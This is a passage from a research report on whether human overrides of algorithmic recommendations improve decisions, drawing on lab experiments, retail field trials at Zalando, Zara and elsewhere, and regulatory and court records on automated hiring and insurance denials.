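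Choices matched the advice much more closely in the experiment in *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025). The team, mostly at the University of Washington, recruited 528 US residents online, without specifically seeking people who hire for a living. Participants read a job description and five résumés, and had four minutes to choose three people to interview. Two candidates were White, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the group. A pre-test had shown that these four were about equally qualified. The fifth was clearly unsuitable and was included to check participants' attention.

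Each participant did this four times, first without advice and then with simulated AI recommendations that were even-handed, moderately biased or severely biased. The moderate bias copied what the researchers had measured in real language models, or reversed it. With severe bias, the AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. Since participants had to pick three people, any valid choice favoured one group two to one. For well-paid jobs, the results were:

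| Advice | Share of AI advice favouring White candidates | Share of participants' choices favouring White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 49% |
| Even-handed | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias for White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias for White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against White candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants reproduced moderate bias in the recommendations almost exactly, and followed it slightly less only when it was severe. Choices for low-paid jobs followed a similar pattern. In an exploratory analysis, hiring experience made no detectable difference. Even people who called the recommendations poor or unimportant often followed them. Among those who thought them unimportant, severe bias that fitted common stereotypes had little effect on their choices, but bias in the other direction shifted their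 choices by about 49 percentage points. They may have recognised the familiar kind of discrimination more easily.

These figures should be read with care because the suitable candidates were equally good, so accepting any single recommendation was defensible. The fault was in the pattern of the AI's recommendations, which is hard to see in four decisions. The researchers also discarded the 15% of trials in which someone chose the unsuitable fifth candidate. The AI never recommended that candidate, so this removed some cases in which people went against its advice, though they did so for a bad reason.

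Differences in study design may explain much of the gap between Wilson's participants and the HR and banking professionals. Wilson and colleagues deliberately gave people little reason to prefer one candidate, so the AI's tick could decide their choice. The European professionals saw applicants who differed in education, income and interview score, and had written down their own preferences before seeing any advice.

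### The right to adjust, and the work of correcting

Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova tested something close to an override clause by letting some participants change a recommendation and making others accept it. In autumn 2021 they asked 292 students at ETH Zurich to predict how well people had done in a maths test, using short personal profiles. *Putting a Human in the Loop*, their summary of the experiment on Oxford Law Blogs, reports that participants could take an estimate from either a statistical model or other people. The two sources gave almost identical estimates, and participants knew that the two were equally accurate on average.

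Participants chose the model 66% of the time when they had to accept its estimate unchanged. Letting them adjust the estimate raised this by 7 percentage points and made them more confident in their predictions, but their adjustments made the final predictions less accurate. They were less likely to adjust an estimate that was far off than one that was nearly right, and when they did adjust a bad one, they tended to change it by less.

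In this experiment, the right to override made people more comfortable with the model but no better at supervising it. A company could therefore mistake extra willingness to use the software for a sign that its clause is working. The students had very little information, though. A short profile rarely shows that an estimate is badly wrong, whereas a head of pricing may have a warehouse report that does.

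In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) gave 2,784 US adults a task where the right answer was on the screen. Bengio and colleagues cite this experiment when discussing the effort of correcting errors. Participants checked ten figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. The researchers controlled the suggestions and made the first three either all right or all wrong. Some participants also had to enter a correction whenever they flagged an error, and some could earn a bonus for good performance.

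People who had to supply a correction accepted more wrong suggestions. The bonus had no consistent effect. A firm that requires managers to justify every override in writing may therefore get better reasons for the overrides they make but discourage others they should make.

Participants' attitudes to AI, surveyed a week earlier, predicted performance better than age or other demographic characteristics. Participants sceptical of AI found more errors and were more accurate overall, while those who favoured automation relied on it too much. Researchers can't assign attitudes at random, so something else about the sceptics may explain their results. Scepticism also helps most where errors are common, whereas the recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study were less accurate because they doubted a program that was almost always right.

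### Why people seem both too trusting and too suspicious

In experiments in the Netherlands, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found that people followed a prediction from an algorithm no more readily than the same prediction from a human expert. In one experiment, people showed selective adherence, meaning they were more willing to follow advice from either source when it matched a stereotype about a social group. Civil servants in a later experiment did not show this pattern, possibly because a national scandal over a discriminatory algorithm had just made them more alert to the danger.

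This result conflicts less with the flight simulator study than it first appears to, because the two studies made different comparisons. Skitka and her colleagues compared people who had an aid with people who had none, and found that the aid made people miss things. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc compared advice from a machine with advice from a person. People could defer too much to both without the experiment showing any special deference to machines. For example, a department head who used to sign whatever HR proposed and now signs whatever the software proposes is no more deferential than before, but still isn't checking the proposals.

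*Believing or doubting*, Barot's 2024 literature review for the French data protection regulator, describes a 2021 experiment in which Susanne Gaube and colleagues gave doctors diagnostic advice labelled as coming from either an AI or a human. Humans had written all of it. The more expert doctors rated the advice lower when they thought it came from an AI, but bad advice harmed their diagnoses whichever label it carried. Barot suggests that the doctors may have been influenced simply because they hadn't formed their own view before seeing the advice. If so, a firm might improve its managers' reviews more by having them judge each case before they see the system's advice than by warning them about computers.

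Whether people seem to rely on a program too much or too little also depends on the benchmark. Dell'Acqua's recruiters with the 85%-accurate program missed nearly half of its errors, which looks like automation bias. But those same decisions were 11 percentage points less accurate than the program alone, which looks like algorithm aversion.

Both patterns appear whenever people can't tell good outputs from bad ones. Suppose a manager overrides 30% of the software's yes-or-no recommendations at random, and the software is right 85% of the time. Out of 100 recommendations, the manager catches four or five of the 15 errors but also overturns about 25 of the 85 correct recommendations, so accuracy falls from 85% to 64%. A researcher would call this manager too trusting after examining only the errors, and too suspicious after examining only the correct recommendations. Changing how much the manager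 trusts the software would reduce one kind of mistake but increase the other.

People may fail to tell the difference because they lack evidence. The Zurich students had only a short profile, and Wilson's participants saw equally qualified candidates. In the flight simulator, however, the gauges gave perfect evidence. Students without an aid almost always used it, so those with the aid must have stopped looking at the gauges or believing them. A firm can respond to a lack of evidence by giving its managers more information, but that would not have helped students who were already ignoring a reliable gauge.

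Experts have more evidence than novices, but they don't reliably use it better. According to Barot, experts generally rely on algorithms less than novices do, which helps them reject bad advice but can also make them overconfident. Barot cites a 2021 study by Jacobs and others in which clinicians chose treatments for fictitious psychiatric patients. Clinicians who saw a machine-learning system's recommendations did about as well as those who didn't, and both groups did worse than the system alone. When the system was wrong, clinicians who saw its recommendations did worse than those who didn't. Clinicians who were more familiar with such systems followed the recommendations less often, whether they were good or bad.

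Barot notes that very short deadlines, by contrast, lead people to stay close to the algorithm's suggestion, and that advice probably has most influence when the decision-maker is uncertain. A department head is likely to be most uncertain about borderline applicants, which is also where Dell'Acqua told his recruiters to expect the software's mistakes.

### What an experiment leaves out

Companies usually justify keeping a manager in charge by saying that the manager knows things the software doesn't. A department head may know, for example, that the team needs someone patient or that a particular former employer trains its staff well. Most of these studies removed that advantage. Gaudeul and colleagues limited their AI to the information that participants also saw, and Dell'Acqua told his recruiters to ignore everything except mathematics. When software has the same facts as the manager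 and only has to predict one narrow quantity, it has a good chance of doing better. The professionals in the European study believed they were better than AI at judging an applicant's particular situation and softer qualities. The experiment couldn't test that belief, which many overconfident people also hold.

The stakes were also small. Participants who chose badly only lost part of a bonus, whereas a department head has to work with the person hired and may therefore examine a doubtful candidate more carefully. But a department head may also have reasons to approve quickly that participants lacked, such as a vacancy that is holding up a project or a superior who paid for the software.

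Experimenters also plant errors often enough to count them. The flight aid failed on 12 events in 100, and Dell'Acqua's imperfect programs were wrong about 15 and 25 times in 100. A pricing system might make one serious mistake in several thousand outputs. People who have seen no error for months may well stop looking, and an hour-long experiment can't show this. Over the same months, though, a careful head might learn where the software tends to go wrong. Dell'Acqua's recruiters got feedback on twelve applications before the test, but a head who rejects an applicant gets none, so it is uncertain how much a head would learn from practice alone.

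These differences don't all point the same way, so the catch rates above may not apply to a company. Still, those rates make it unsafe to assume that a manager who has the right to overrule the software will notice when to do it. Researchers have also studied overrides inside firms, where managers have local knowledge and the effects can be measured in sales, costs or the performance of the people they hired.

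## When managers override, do they improve the decision?

In field experiments at three retailers, when managers could override freely, sales fell at a vending-machine company, profit fell at a car-parts chain, and profit hardly changed at the fashion retailer Zalando. At each firm, though, some kinds of override helped.

### How selective a manager has to be

Suppose the hypothetical firm's pricing software sets 1,000 prices and gets 5% of them wrong. The head of pricing catches 30% of the wrong prices and mistakenly changes 3% of the right ones. The 30% rate is low but believable, given how many errors people miss in laboratory experiments.

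| | Software alone | With the head's overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong prices left in place | 50 | 35 |
| Right prices that the head spoils | 0 | 28.5 |
| **Wrong prices in total** | **50** | **63.5** |

The head is ten times as likely to change a wrong price as a right one, yet the firm ends up with 13.5 more wrong prices than it would have without overrides. With Dell'Acqua's 85%-accurate program, overrides helped only if the catch rate was more than 5.7 times the false override rate. Here there are 19 right prices for every wrong one, so the catch rate must be more than 19 times as high. If the head catches 30% of the errors, overrides help only if the head wrongly changes fewer than 1.6% of the right prices.

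The calculation assumes that every override of a wrong price corrects it. If the head replaces five of the 15 caught prices with another wrong price, the total rises to 68.5. The calculation also assumes that all mistakes are equally expensive, which they seldom are. The head makes 15 catches and 28.5 false overrides, so the overrides pay off if a caught error would have cost on average more than 1.9 times as much as a false override. Overrides may therefore be well worthwhile even if the head misses small errors, provided the head stops the ruinous ones.

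The head changes 43.5 prices in 1,000, an override rate of 4.35%. The same rate is compatible with very different results:

| Where the 43.5 overrides fall | Wrong prices afterwards |
|---|---|
| All on wrong prices | 6.5 |
| 15 on wrong prices, 28.5 on right ones | 63.5 |
| At random | 89 |
| All on right prices | 93.5 |

Field experiments can measure the effect of overrides without anyone having to judge which outputs were wrong. A firm lets overrides take effect for some workers or products but not for others, then compares sales, stock or profit. The difference is the combined effect of overrides that corrected errors and overrides that introduced them, each weighted by how much it changed the result.

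### A limit of two overrides per machine

A large Chinese retailer with more than 59,000 smart vending machines uses software to decide how to restock them. *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment there that randomly assigned 553 workers to three groups. The first group could not override the software, the second could override it freely, and the third could stock less than the software specified for at most two products per machine.

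Letting workers override freely reduced inventory by 1.95% but also cut sales by 1.19%. Limiting them to two overrides reduced inventory by 1.28%, about two thirds as much, without hurting sales. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to better choices, because workers had to save their two overrides for the products where they mattered most.

The earlier example shows how a limit on overrides can turn a harmful right into a useful one. Suppose the head of pricing may change only 15 of the 1,000 prices, concentrates on the clearest cases, and corrects ten errors while adding five new ones. Forty of the software's 50 errors remain, so the total falls to 45. The head now catches only 20% of the errors, down from 30%, but changes far fewer correct prices to wrong ones.

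Experienced workers gained most from the limit. The gains were also larger for products with high incentives and for those whose sales were still growing. In a simulation, tailoring the policy to individuals raised the probability of a sale by a further 9.1%, but the retailer has not shown this in practice.

A fixed limit on overrides suits software that makes occasional, scattered mistakes. If an office building closes for a month, the software may be wrong about every product in its vending machine, and a worker with two overrides can correct only two of them. It is also uncertain whether the free overrides lost money overall, since holding less stock saves money, which may offset some of the lost sales.

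### Zalando's two experiments

At Zalando, the price set by its pricing software takes effect unless someone changes it. Each week the software forecasts demand for every product in every country at 15 possible discounts, then chooses a discount between 0% and 70% to maximize profit while meeting a revenue target. Category managers, who each handle one part of the range, such as men's outdoor sportswear, can replace that price with a lower one. They propose the same discount in every country. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports that these overrides made up about 7% of daily price observations and accounted for about 15% of revenue.

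A pricing manager in each country must approve the overrides, but they hardly check individual prices. The managers accept or reject products in batches that can hold thousands of items, and look only at whether the overall level of discounts fits the country's business constraints.

Huelden and colleagues, three of whom worked at Zalando, measured the value of the overrides by blocking them for some products and allowing them for others. The first experiment covered about 32,000 products in 12 countries and ran for 15 days without the category managers' knowledge. To limit the risk to the business, the researchers blocked only overrides they expected to do badly. They used Zalando's forecasts to compare the profit margin at the manager's price with the margin at the software's price, ranked the overrides by the difference, and selected the bottom half.

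The second experiment covered about 650,000 products in eight countries and lasted 13 days. This time the researchers blocked every override in the treatment group, whatever its predicted quality. The table shows how blocking affected the products that managers had tried to reprice.

| Overrides blocked | Price | Units sold | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: predicted worse half | +30% | −65% | −60% | +237% |
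| Second experiment: all | +14% | −39% | −38% | −13% (not significant) |
| Second experiment: predicted worse half | +14% | −27% | −21% | +11% (not significant) |
| Second experiment: predicted better half | +14% | −50% | −51% | −32% |

A rise in profit after blocking the overrides means they had been costing Zalando money. In the first experiment, the company sold far fewer of these products but earned much more from them. The 237% increase is so large partly because profit was low to begin with. When the researchers split these products into two groups by predicted quality, one group was losing money on average with the overrides in place.

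The second experiment came out differently because it also blocked the good overrides. Blocking the better half cut profit by about a third, which outweighed any gain from blocking the worse half. That gain was small enough to be due to chance, which Huelden and colleagues attribute to the smaller number of products in the comparison. Blocking had no clear effect on profit across Zalando's whole range, most of which nobody had tried to reprice. If the company had run only the first experiment, it might have abolished the right to override and lost the good overrides too.

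Blocking left a lot of stock unsold, though, and the two-week experiments were too short to show whether Zalando later had to sell it even more cheaply.

### Predicting which overrides are good

The uniform discounts across countries explain some of the bad overrides. A price cut that clears slow-selling boots in one country loses revenue in another where customers are still paying full price. When the researchers blocked the overrides, prices for the same product varied more between countries.

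Huelden and colleagues believe that the most profitable overrides came from managers going beyond the safety limits Zalando sets for its software. These limits, such as a maximum price change from one week to the next, exist because forecasts are unreliable far outside normal conditions. A manager might know that a style has gone out of fashion, for example, and make a deep price cut that the forecast also supports but the limits prevent the software from making. The researchers say that this mechanism needs further study.

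They suggest using the predicted margin to block poor overrides and let good ones through. This could work well for everyday pricing, but it is risky as a protection against automation bias because the filter relies on the system's own forecast. If the forecast is wrong because of bad data, a manager's correction to the price will look like a mistake, and the filter may block it. The experiments measured averages over thousands of products, so they don't show how often this would happen.

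Zalando has since changed what people decide during sales campaigns, which take up about 35% of the year. Birr, Huelden and colleagues (2026), in *High-Frequency Pricing at Scale for E-Commerce*, describe software that prepares several complete sets of discounts for a campaign. Each set maximises

*long-term profit + α × revenue*

with a different value of α, which is the amount of long-term profit the company will give up for one more euro of revenue now. Managers compare the predicted results and choose a set. They therefore decide how to balance two goals, which the software can't do for them, and leave the individual prices to the software. They can still intervene by hand in unforeseen circumstances such as the COVID-19 pandemic.

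In 23 experiments across 12 markets, Zalando's new system earned about 6% more profit than the earlier mix of software, manual analysis and rules of thumb. The company changed the forecasts and the pricing goal at the same time, so the experiments cannot isolate how much of the gain came from reducing manual work.

### Where managers know more than the software

Two other studies help show when a manager's knowledge is worth more than the software's consistency. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) worked with a retailer of replacement car parts whose merchants could override a data-driven decision tool. The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall, but they raised it for products in their growth stage and lowered it for mature or declining products.

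The vending-machine workers also did best with products whose sales were growing. This is probably because software learns from past sales, and a product that has only just begun to sell has few of them. A merchant may already have heard from customers why they want it. For a product that has sold steadily for ten years, the merchant probably knows little that isn't in the sales records.

Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer (2023), in *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions*, found a similar division at an aluminium retailer. They used past transactions to model how each salesperson set prices. In a field experiment, salespeople saw the price from their own model while preparing a quote, and profit on those quotes was 11% higher than in a control group. The model had less information than the salesperson about the particular deal but priced more consistently over time. In further calculations,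 the salespeople's prices earned more than the model's on unusual or complex quotes.

A manager who overrode only in such cases might well meet the demanding ratio in the first example. People may not be that selective, however. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* puts forward the hypothesis that people average their own prediction with the algorithm's, and give their own the same weight whether or not they know something the algorithm doesn't:

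*final prediction = w × own prediction + (1 − w) × algorithm's prediction*

Suppose the software predicts sales of 100 heaters, the head of pricing predicts 60, and *w* is one half. In an ordinary week, the head's 60 is only a guess, and the software's 100 is right. In another week, the head knows that a large customer has cancelled an order, and 60 is right. The head settles on 80 both times, which worsens a correct prediction in the first week and removes only half the error in the second. This habit alone could make one person both worsen good predictions and correct bad ones too little.

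### Old habits at Zara

Managers may also override because they have a different goal from the software's. Zara, the Spanish fashion chain, introduced software that recommends clearance prices and left the final decision to a manager in each country. In a 2008 pilot in two countries, the software had raised clearance revenue by 5.8%. The managers' incentive pay depended on revenue, so Zara expected them to follow the recommendations.

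*Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) found that many managers did not improve the decision when they overrode a recommended price. In the clearance sale of winter 2010, managers in countries where Zara owned the stores followed 61.0% of the recommendations, and managers of franchises followed 46.4%. Most overrides were price cuts. The median recommendation was to leave a price unchanged, while the median decision was to cut it by about 20%.

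Before Zara had the software, managers cut prices when they thought the stock would outlast the sale. They also gave more and more products the same price to have fewer prices to set. The software instead aimed to earn as much revenue as possible, even if some stock went unsold. Each extra week that the stock seemed likely to last made managers about one percentage point more likely to override. When they had more prices to set, managers in own-store countries overrode more often and franchise managers slightly less often. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca conclude that managers were still following the old approach.

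In 2011 Zara then added a measure of the revenue managers were earning to the screen they used, which made no clear difference. In 2012 it put each manager's own result from the same week of the previous year beside that measure, and franchise managers' adherence to the recommendations rose by about 9.5 percentage points compared with managers in own-store countries. Zara made each change everywhere at once, so this evidence is weaker than that from a randomised experiment.

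The study measured how often managers overrode, but not the effect of each override. The pilot's success suggests many were mistakes, though some managers may have known something useful about their own country.

### Losing faith after an error

Zalando's managers told the researchers that they distrusted the pricing software partly because they could not see how it worked. Seeing software make mistakes can also lead people to distrust and avoid it, a tendency that Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named "algorithm aversion" in a 2015 article. In the example above, the software gets 50 of every 1,000 prices wrong, and each error is a reason for the head of pricing to trust it less. The 950 correct prices are less memorable because nothing goes wrong.

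In later experiments, reported in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) asked people to choose between their own forecasts and those of an imperfect algorithm, and paid them for accuracy. Participants were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, and they performed better as a result. They preferred a modifiable algorithm even when they could make only very restricted changes.

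An override right can be worth having even when many overrides are mistakes. People who can change the software's recommendations may use good software that they would otherwise reject, and the benefit of using it can outweigh the harm from their mistakes. This argument is strong for Zara's franchises, which could ignore the recommendations altogether. It is much weaker for Zalando, where the software sets prices by default and managers cannot decline to use it.

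Aversion may also persist because an override removes the evidence that could correct it. Workplace Insight's *Even when machines make better decisions than humans, people still override them* describes research in which people did not always find out whether a machine's recommendation had been right, for instance because they had decided against any follow-up action. In those cases they learned nothing and their trust did not change. Similarly, a head of pricing who halves the price of a heater will never know how many would have sold at full price, and may even take quick sales as proof that the override was right.

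### Ratings that managers don't want to give

Some overrides have little to do with whether the algorithm is right. UNSW BusinessThink's *What's behind the hidden manager bias risk in AI performance reviews?* describes an experiment by Fangbin Lin, Mandy Cheng and Kerry Humphreys in which 242 experienced managers evaluated a hypothetical employee and could use an algorithm's score for customer relationships. About 60% used the algorithm when it recommended a high rating, but only about 42% when it recommended a low one.

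This is selective adherence. The managers' reluctance to use the low rating was associated with worry about damaging their relationship with the employee, not with a belief that the algorithm was faulty. The employee was imaginary, so the effect may be stronger for managers who must deliver bad news in person and then work with the employee every day.

In the hypothetical firm, department heads with this habit would keep flattering appraisal scores and replace unflattering ones. Scores would gradually rise, and employees who needed help might not get it. The firm could not detect this pattern from the overall override rate, but it could by comparing the rates for high and low scores.

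Managers were more willing to use a low rating when they could change the weights that the algorithm gave to different kinds of customer feedback, and 63% then used the rating. Letting them adjust the final score had no such effect. According to UNSW BusinessThink, changing the weights worked because managers felt they understood how the algorithm reached its result. Their ratings may not have become more accurate, though, because a manager who can change the weights might choose ones that favour a particular employee.

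### Overrides that come too late

Even a justified override may not repair the damage. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, studied this in an experiment with 647 customer service workers on Taobao, Alibaba's main shopping platform. For 17 days in August 2024, 302 of them supervised an AI agent that handled routine chats. They could take over a chat whenever they thought it necessary, and monitoring software also handed them chats when it detected a problem. The other 345 workers handled every chat themselves.

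The AI shortened the chats, and customers came back with the same problem about as often as before, but they rated the routine chats substantially lower. Workers generally kept service quality up when the AI handed over a chat because it could not solve a technical problem. They were less successful when it handed over a chat because the customer was already frustrated, and in these chats they sent fewer messages and did less to find a solution. Workers who stepped in on their own initiative, before the customer's mood worsened, limited the damage better.

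Part of this difference may come from the customers, since frustrated customers would probably have given lower ratings anyway. Alibaba assigned workers to the two groups at random but did not randomise when they intervened. The AI also helped with chats it did not handle, because its supervisors could pay more attention to the chats that needed a person from the start.

A late override can achieve even less in a dismissal than in pricing. If a department head reverses a mistaken dismissal after the employee has found another job, the reversal has little practical effect.

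### What sales and profit leave out

The retail experiments measure average results over a few weeks, so they provide little evidence about rare disasters. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca mention pricing software that listed a textbook at $23 million, and a fault that priced thousands of products at £0.01 and cost some small sellers up to £100,000. A manager who stops one such error may make up for years of slightly harmful overrides, but an experiment would miss this benefit if no such error occurred while it ran.

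Short experiments can also miss changes in managers' behaviour. *Examining Behavioral Biases in Discretionary Pricing* reports that store managers at a pharmacy chain began to use their new authority over prices only after two months.

Profit also reflects only the firm's interests. Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025), in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, had participants play competing sellers in a laboratory market. Some could use an algorithm that had learned to keep prices high together with its competitor. Participants adopted it more readily when they could override its recommendations, but they often overrode them, and many undercut the high price to win customers. By the last of the five games, their prices were lower than those of participants who had no algorithm. The two sellers together earned less, but customers would have benefited from these overrides.

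It is harder to tell whether overrides improve decisions in hiring, appraisal and dismissal, because there is often no agreed measure of a good decision. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a study of college admissions, notes that much of the research judges people's reliance on algorithms against a known right answer. Zalando can calculate what it earned on a pair of boots, but a firm cannot observe how an applicant it rejected would have performed. Even a reliable measure of job performance would not show whether the firm had treated the applicant fairly.

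A person's judgement isn't necessarily fairer than the software's, either. The same study cites earlier research on pretrial detention in which judges' discretion widened racial disparities. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) concludes more generally that laypeople and public servants tend to override algorithms in harmful ways. These findings come from public-sector decisions, where researchers could compare many cases. A department head may dismiss one or two people a year, far too few to reveal a pattern.

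A company also can't weigh a wrongful dismissal the way it weighs a wrong price. In the first example, the head of pricing's overrides did more harm than good because they introduced 28.5 errors and corrected only 15. If the 15 corrections had prevented unfair dismissals, and the 28.5 errors had let underperforming employees stay for another year, many people would prefer to keep the overrides. The company couldn't use sales figures to decide whether to keep them, and it would first have to find out which dismissals were unfair.

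## What happens to the right under workload, targets and blame?

Participants in most of the experiments could give each case some attention, and nobody punished them for disagreeing with the software. A manager at work has a queue of cases, a target to meet and a superior who may ask about an unusual decision. Evidence on how override rights work under these conditions comes mainly from regulators, journalists and court files. Companies contest some of it, and the courts have not yet settled the main disputes.

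### Employers who thought a person was deciding

Between March 2025 and January 2026, the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, asked employers how they used automated recruitment tools. Most thought their tools only supported a human decision. *Recruitment rewired*, the ICO's March 2026 report, concludes that many were probably making solely automated decisions, which are those without meaningful human involvement.

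The ICO's *Introduction* to the report explains that the regulator looked for likely users of such tools by searching the web, vendors' case studies, privacy notices and careers pages. It contacted 37 employers, met some by video and corresponded with the rest, and read documents such as their risk assessments. It judged that 16 of them were probably making solely automated decisions about candidates, and all 16 agreed to act on its recommendations.

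Those 16 are 43% of the group, but the rate among all UK employers may be very different, since the ICO picked companies that seemed likely to automate. The companies took part voluntarily, and the ICO did not audit or formally investigate them. According to the ICO's *Key findings*, the work covered employers' processes and not the outcomes, so it gives no estimate of how many good candidates employers wrongly rejected.

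The employers generally required hiring managers to look at the scores on a dashboard and select candidates for the next stage by hand, but could not consistently show how they kept managers from relying too heavily on the scores when many people applied. The ICO often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates.

In one of the ICO's case studies, a tool labels each candidate red, amber or green, and a manager can read every candidate's answers. The manager is trained to review every score, but in practice concentrates on the greens, may read some of the ambers, and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO counts the rejection of the reds as solely automated, although the manager makes the final click. The same manager, with the same right to override the tool, may exercise real judgement over the greens.

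The manager can see the applicants marked red, unlike the 380 whom the filter removed in the earlier example. A manager who has time to open their applications but never does is showing automation bias. But one company in the ICO's report receives around 10,000 applications for 100 places. At the recruiters' median of 31 seconds per résumé, reading each one once would take 86 hours. The ICO acknowledges this conflict between saving labour and reviewing every rejection properly.

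Some employers don't claim that anyone reviews their automated rejections. The ICO cites a survey by Zinc, which sells background checks, in which 37% of 1,000 UK HR and recruitment professionals said they automated rejections entirely. The ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) warns applicants that an employer may reject them for a low score before a recruiter can review it. UK law now allows this if the employer provides certain safeguards. Applicants can be worse off when an employer wrongly believes a manager is deciding, because that employer sees no need for the safeguards.

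### Cigna's bulk denials

In 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Many US states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. At Cigna, a system called PxDx compared each procedure with the patient's diagnosis and flagged mismatches. Doctors then signed the denials in batches, which a former Cigna doctor said took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

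The reporters relied on internal documents and on former employees, most of them anonymous. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". The company said it created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that describing its doctors as rejecting claims without examining them was incorrect.

Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which it and a group of patients suing it each summarised their case. It argues that its doctors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information from the claim before they approved a denial. Cigna (2025) also denies, in its answer to the patients' complaint, that PxDx is an "algorithm". The two sides disagree about how carefully the doctors reviewed claims, but even Cigna's summary does not mention the patient's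 medical records.

A fast denial may still be correct, since comparing two codes may be enough if a plan doesn't cover a test for a particular condition. But some errors only show up in the patient's file. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed after Cigna refused to pay $350 for a vitamin D test. The test had confirmed a deficiency, yet a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer found it justified, and Cigna paid.

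Cigna estimated in an internal document that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx denial. Appeals are a poor measure of the error rate. ProPublica later reported a congressional committee's figures on a different kind of Cigna decision, whether to approve treatment in advance under its Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans for older and disabled Americans. Patients appealed about one in five refusals and won about 80% of those appeals, so Cigna reversed about 16% of all its refusals. The error rate could be anywhere from about 16%, if every refusal that nobody appealed was correct, to about 96%, if all of them were wrong.

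The patients' lawsuit has so far produced few findings of fact. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) found, on Cigna's evidence, that three of the six plaintiffs' claims had never gone through PxDx. The judge dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits but let others proceed, including one that Cigna had breached its duties in administering the plans. According to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025), he let these proceed because Cigna's own requirements call for a human doctor to evaluate medical need. A US court generally takes the plaintiffs' allegations as true at that stage, so he did not decide whether the doctors had reviewed anything.

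As of August 2026, the parties were still questioning witnesses. In their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), they proposed giving the plaintiffs until 29 October to ask to represent all affected patients.

### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

A similar lawsuit concerns nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. In November 2023 the health news site STAT reported that naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, had set employees a target of keeping patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the program's estimate. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of its doctors to deny care. UnitedHealth says it does not use the program to decide on coverage.

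UnitedHealth promised in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. The surviving legal claims are about whether it kept that promise, according to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026). The judge left the question of nH Predict's role in those decisions to a later stage of the case.

The order also cites a 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The increase doesn't show that the extra denials were wrong. It also doesn't show that nH Predict caused them, because UnitedHealth brought in naviHealth at the same time, and other changes in staff or procedure may have contributed.

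The judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on the evaluation, pay and discipline of the care coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about this care. These records could show whether employees had real freedom to depart from the estimate. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) then gave the plaintiffs until 14 September to submit expert evidence supporting a class action. The *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) shows that in August the two sides were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence.

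### Warehouse warnings and coding agents

In April 2019 The Verge published documents about an Amazon warehouse in Baltimore. In one, a lawyer for Amazon wrote that the company's system tracked each worker's productivity and generated warnings and dismissals without input from supervisors. Amazon had dismissed about 300 people there for low productivity in just over a year. The company replied that supervisors could override the process and denied that an automatic system dismissed anyone.

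The lawyer's letter and the claim about supervisors can both be true. If a warning takes effect unless a supervisor steps in, the system issues it without the supervisor's input, but the supervisor could still have stopped it. An outsider would need to know how often supervisors stopped warnings, and on what grounds, to judge whether this protected the workers.

AI agents are programs that carry out a task in several steps and may ask a person's permission before a risky one. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of permission requests. It links this figure to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

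In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users let the agent work without asking for approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Yet experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to supervising the work more generally.

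The catch rate can't be calculated from these figures, or from any override rate. The figures also come from the agent's maker and describe people who mostly write software. A programmer can often run the code to see whether it works, but a department head has no similar way to test whether an applicant was wrongly rejected.

### Seconds per case

Denying 300,000 claims at 1.2 seconds each takes 100 hours of doctors' time. A doctor may be able to confirm in 1.2 seconds that two codes don't match, but cannot find out from the records why the patient needed the test. Spending two minutes on each claim would take 10,000 hours, enough to occupy about 31 doctors full time for two months.

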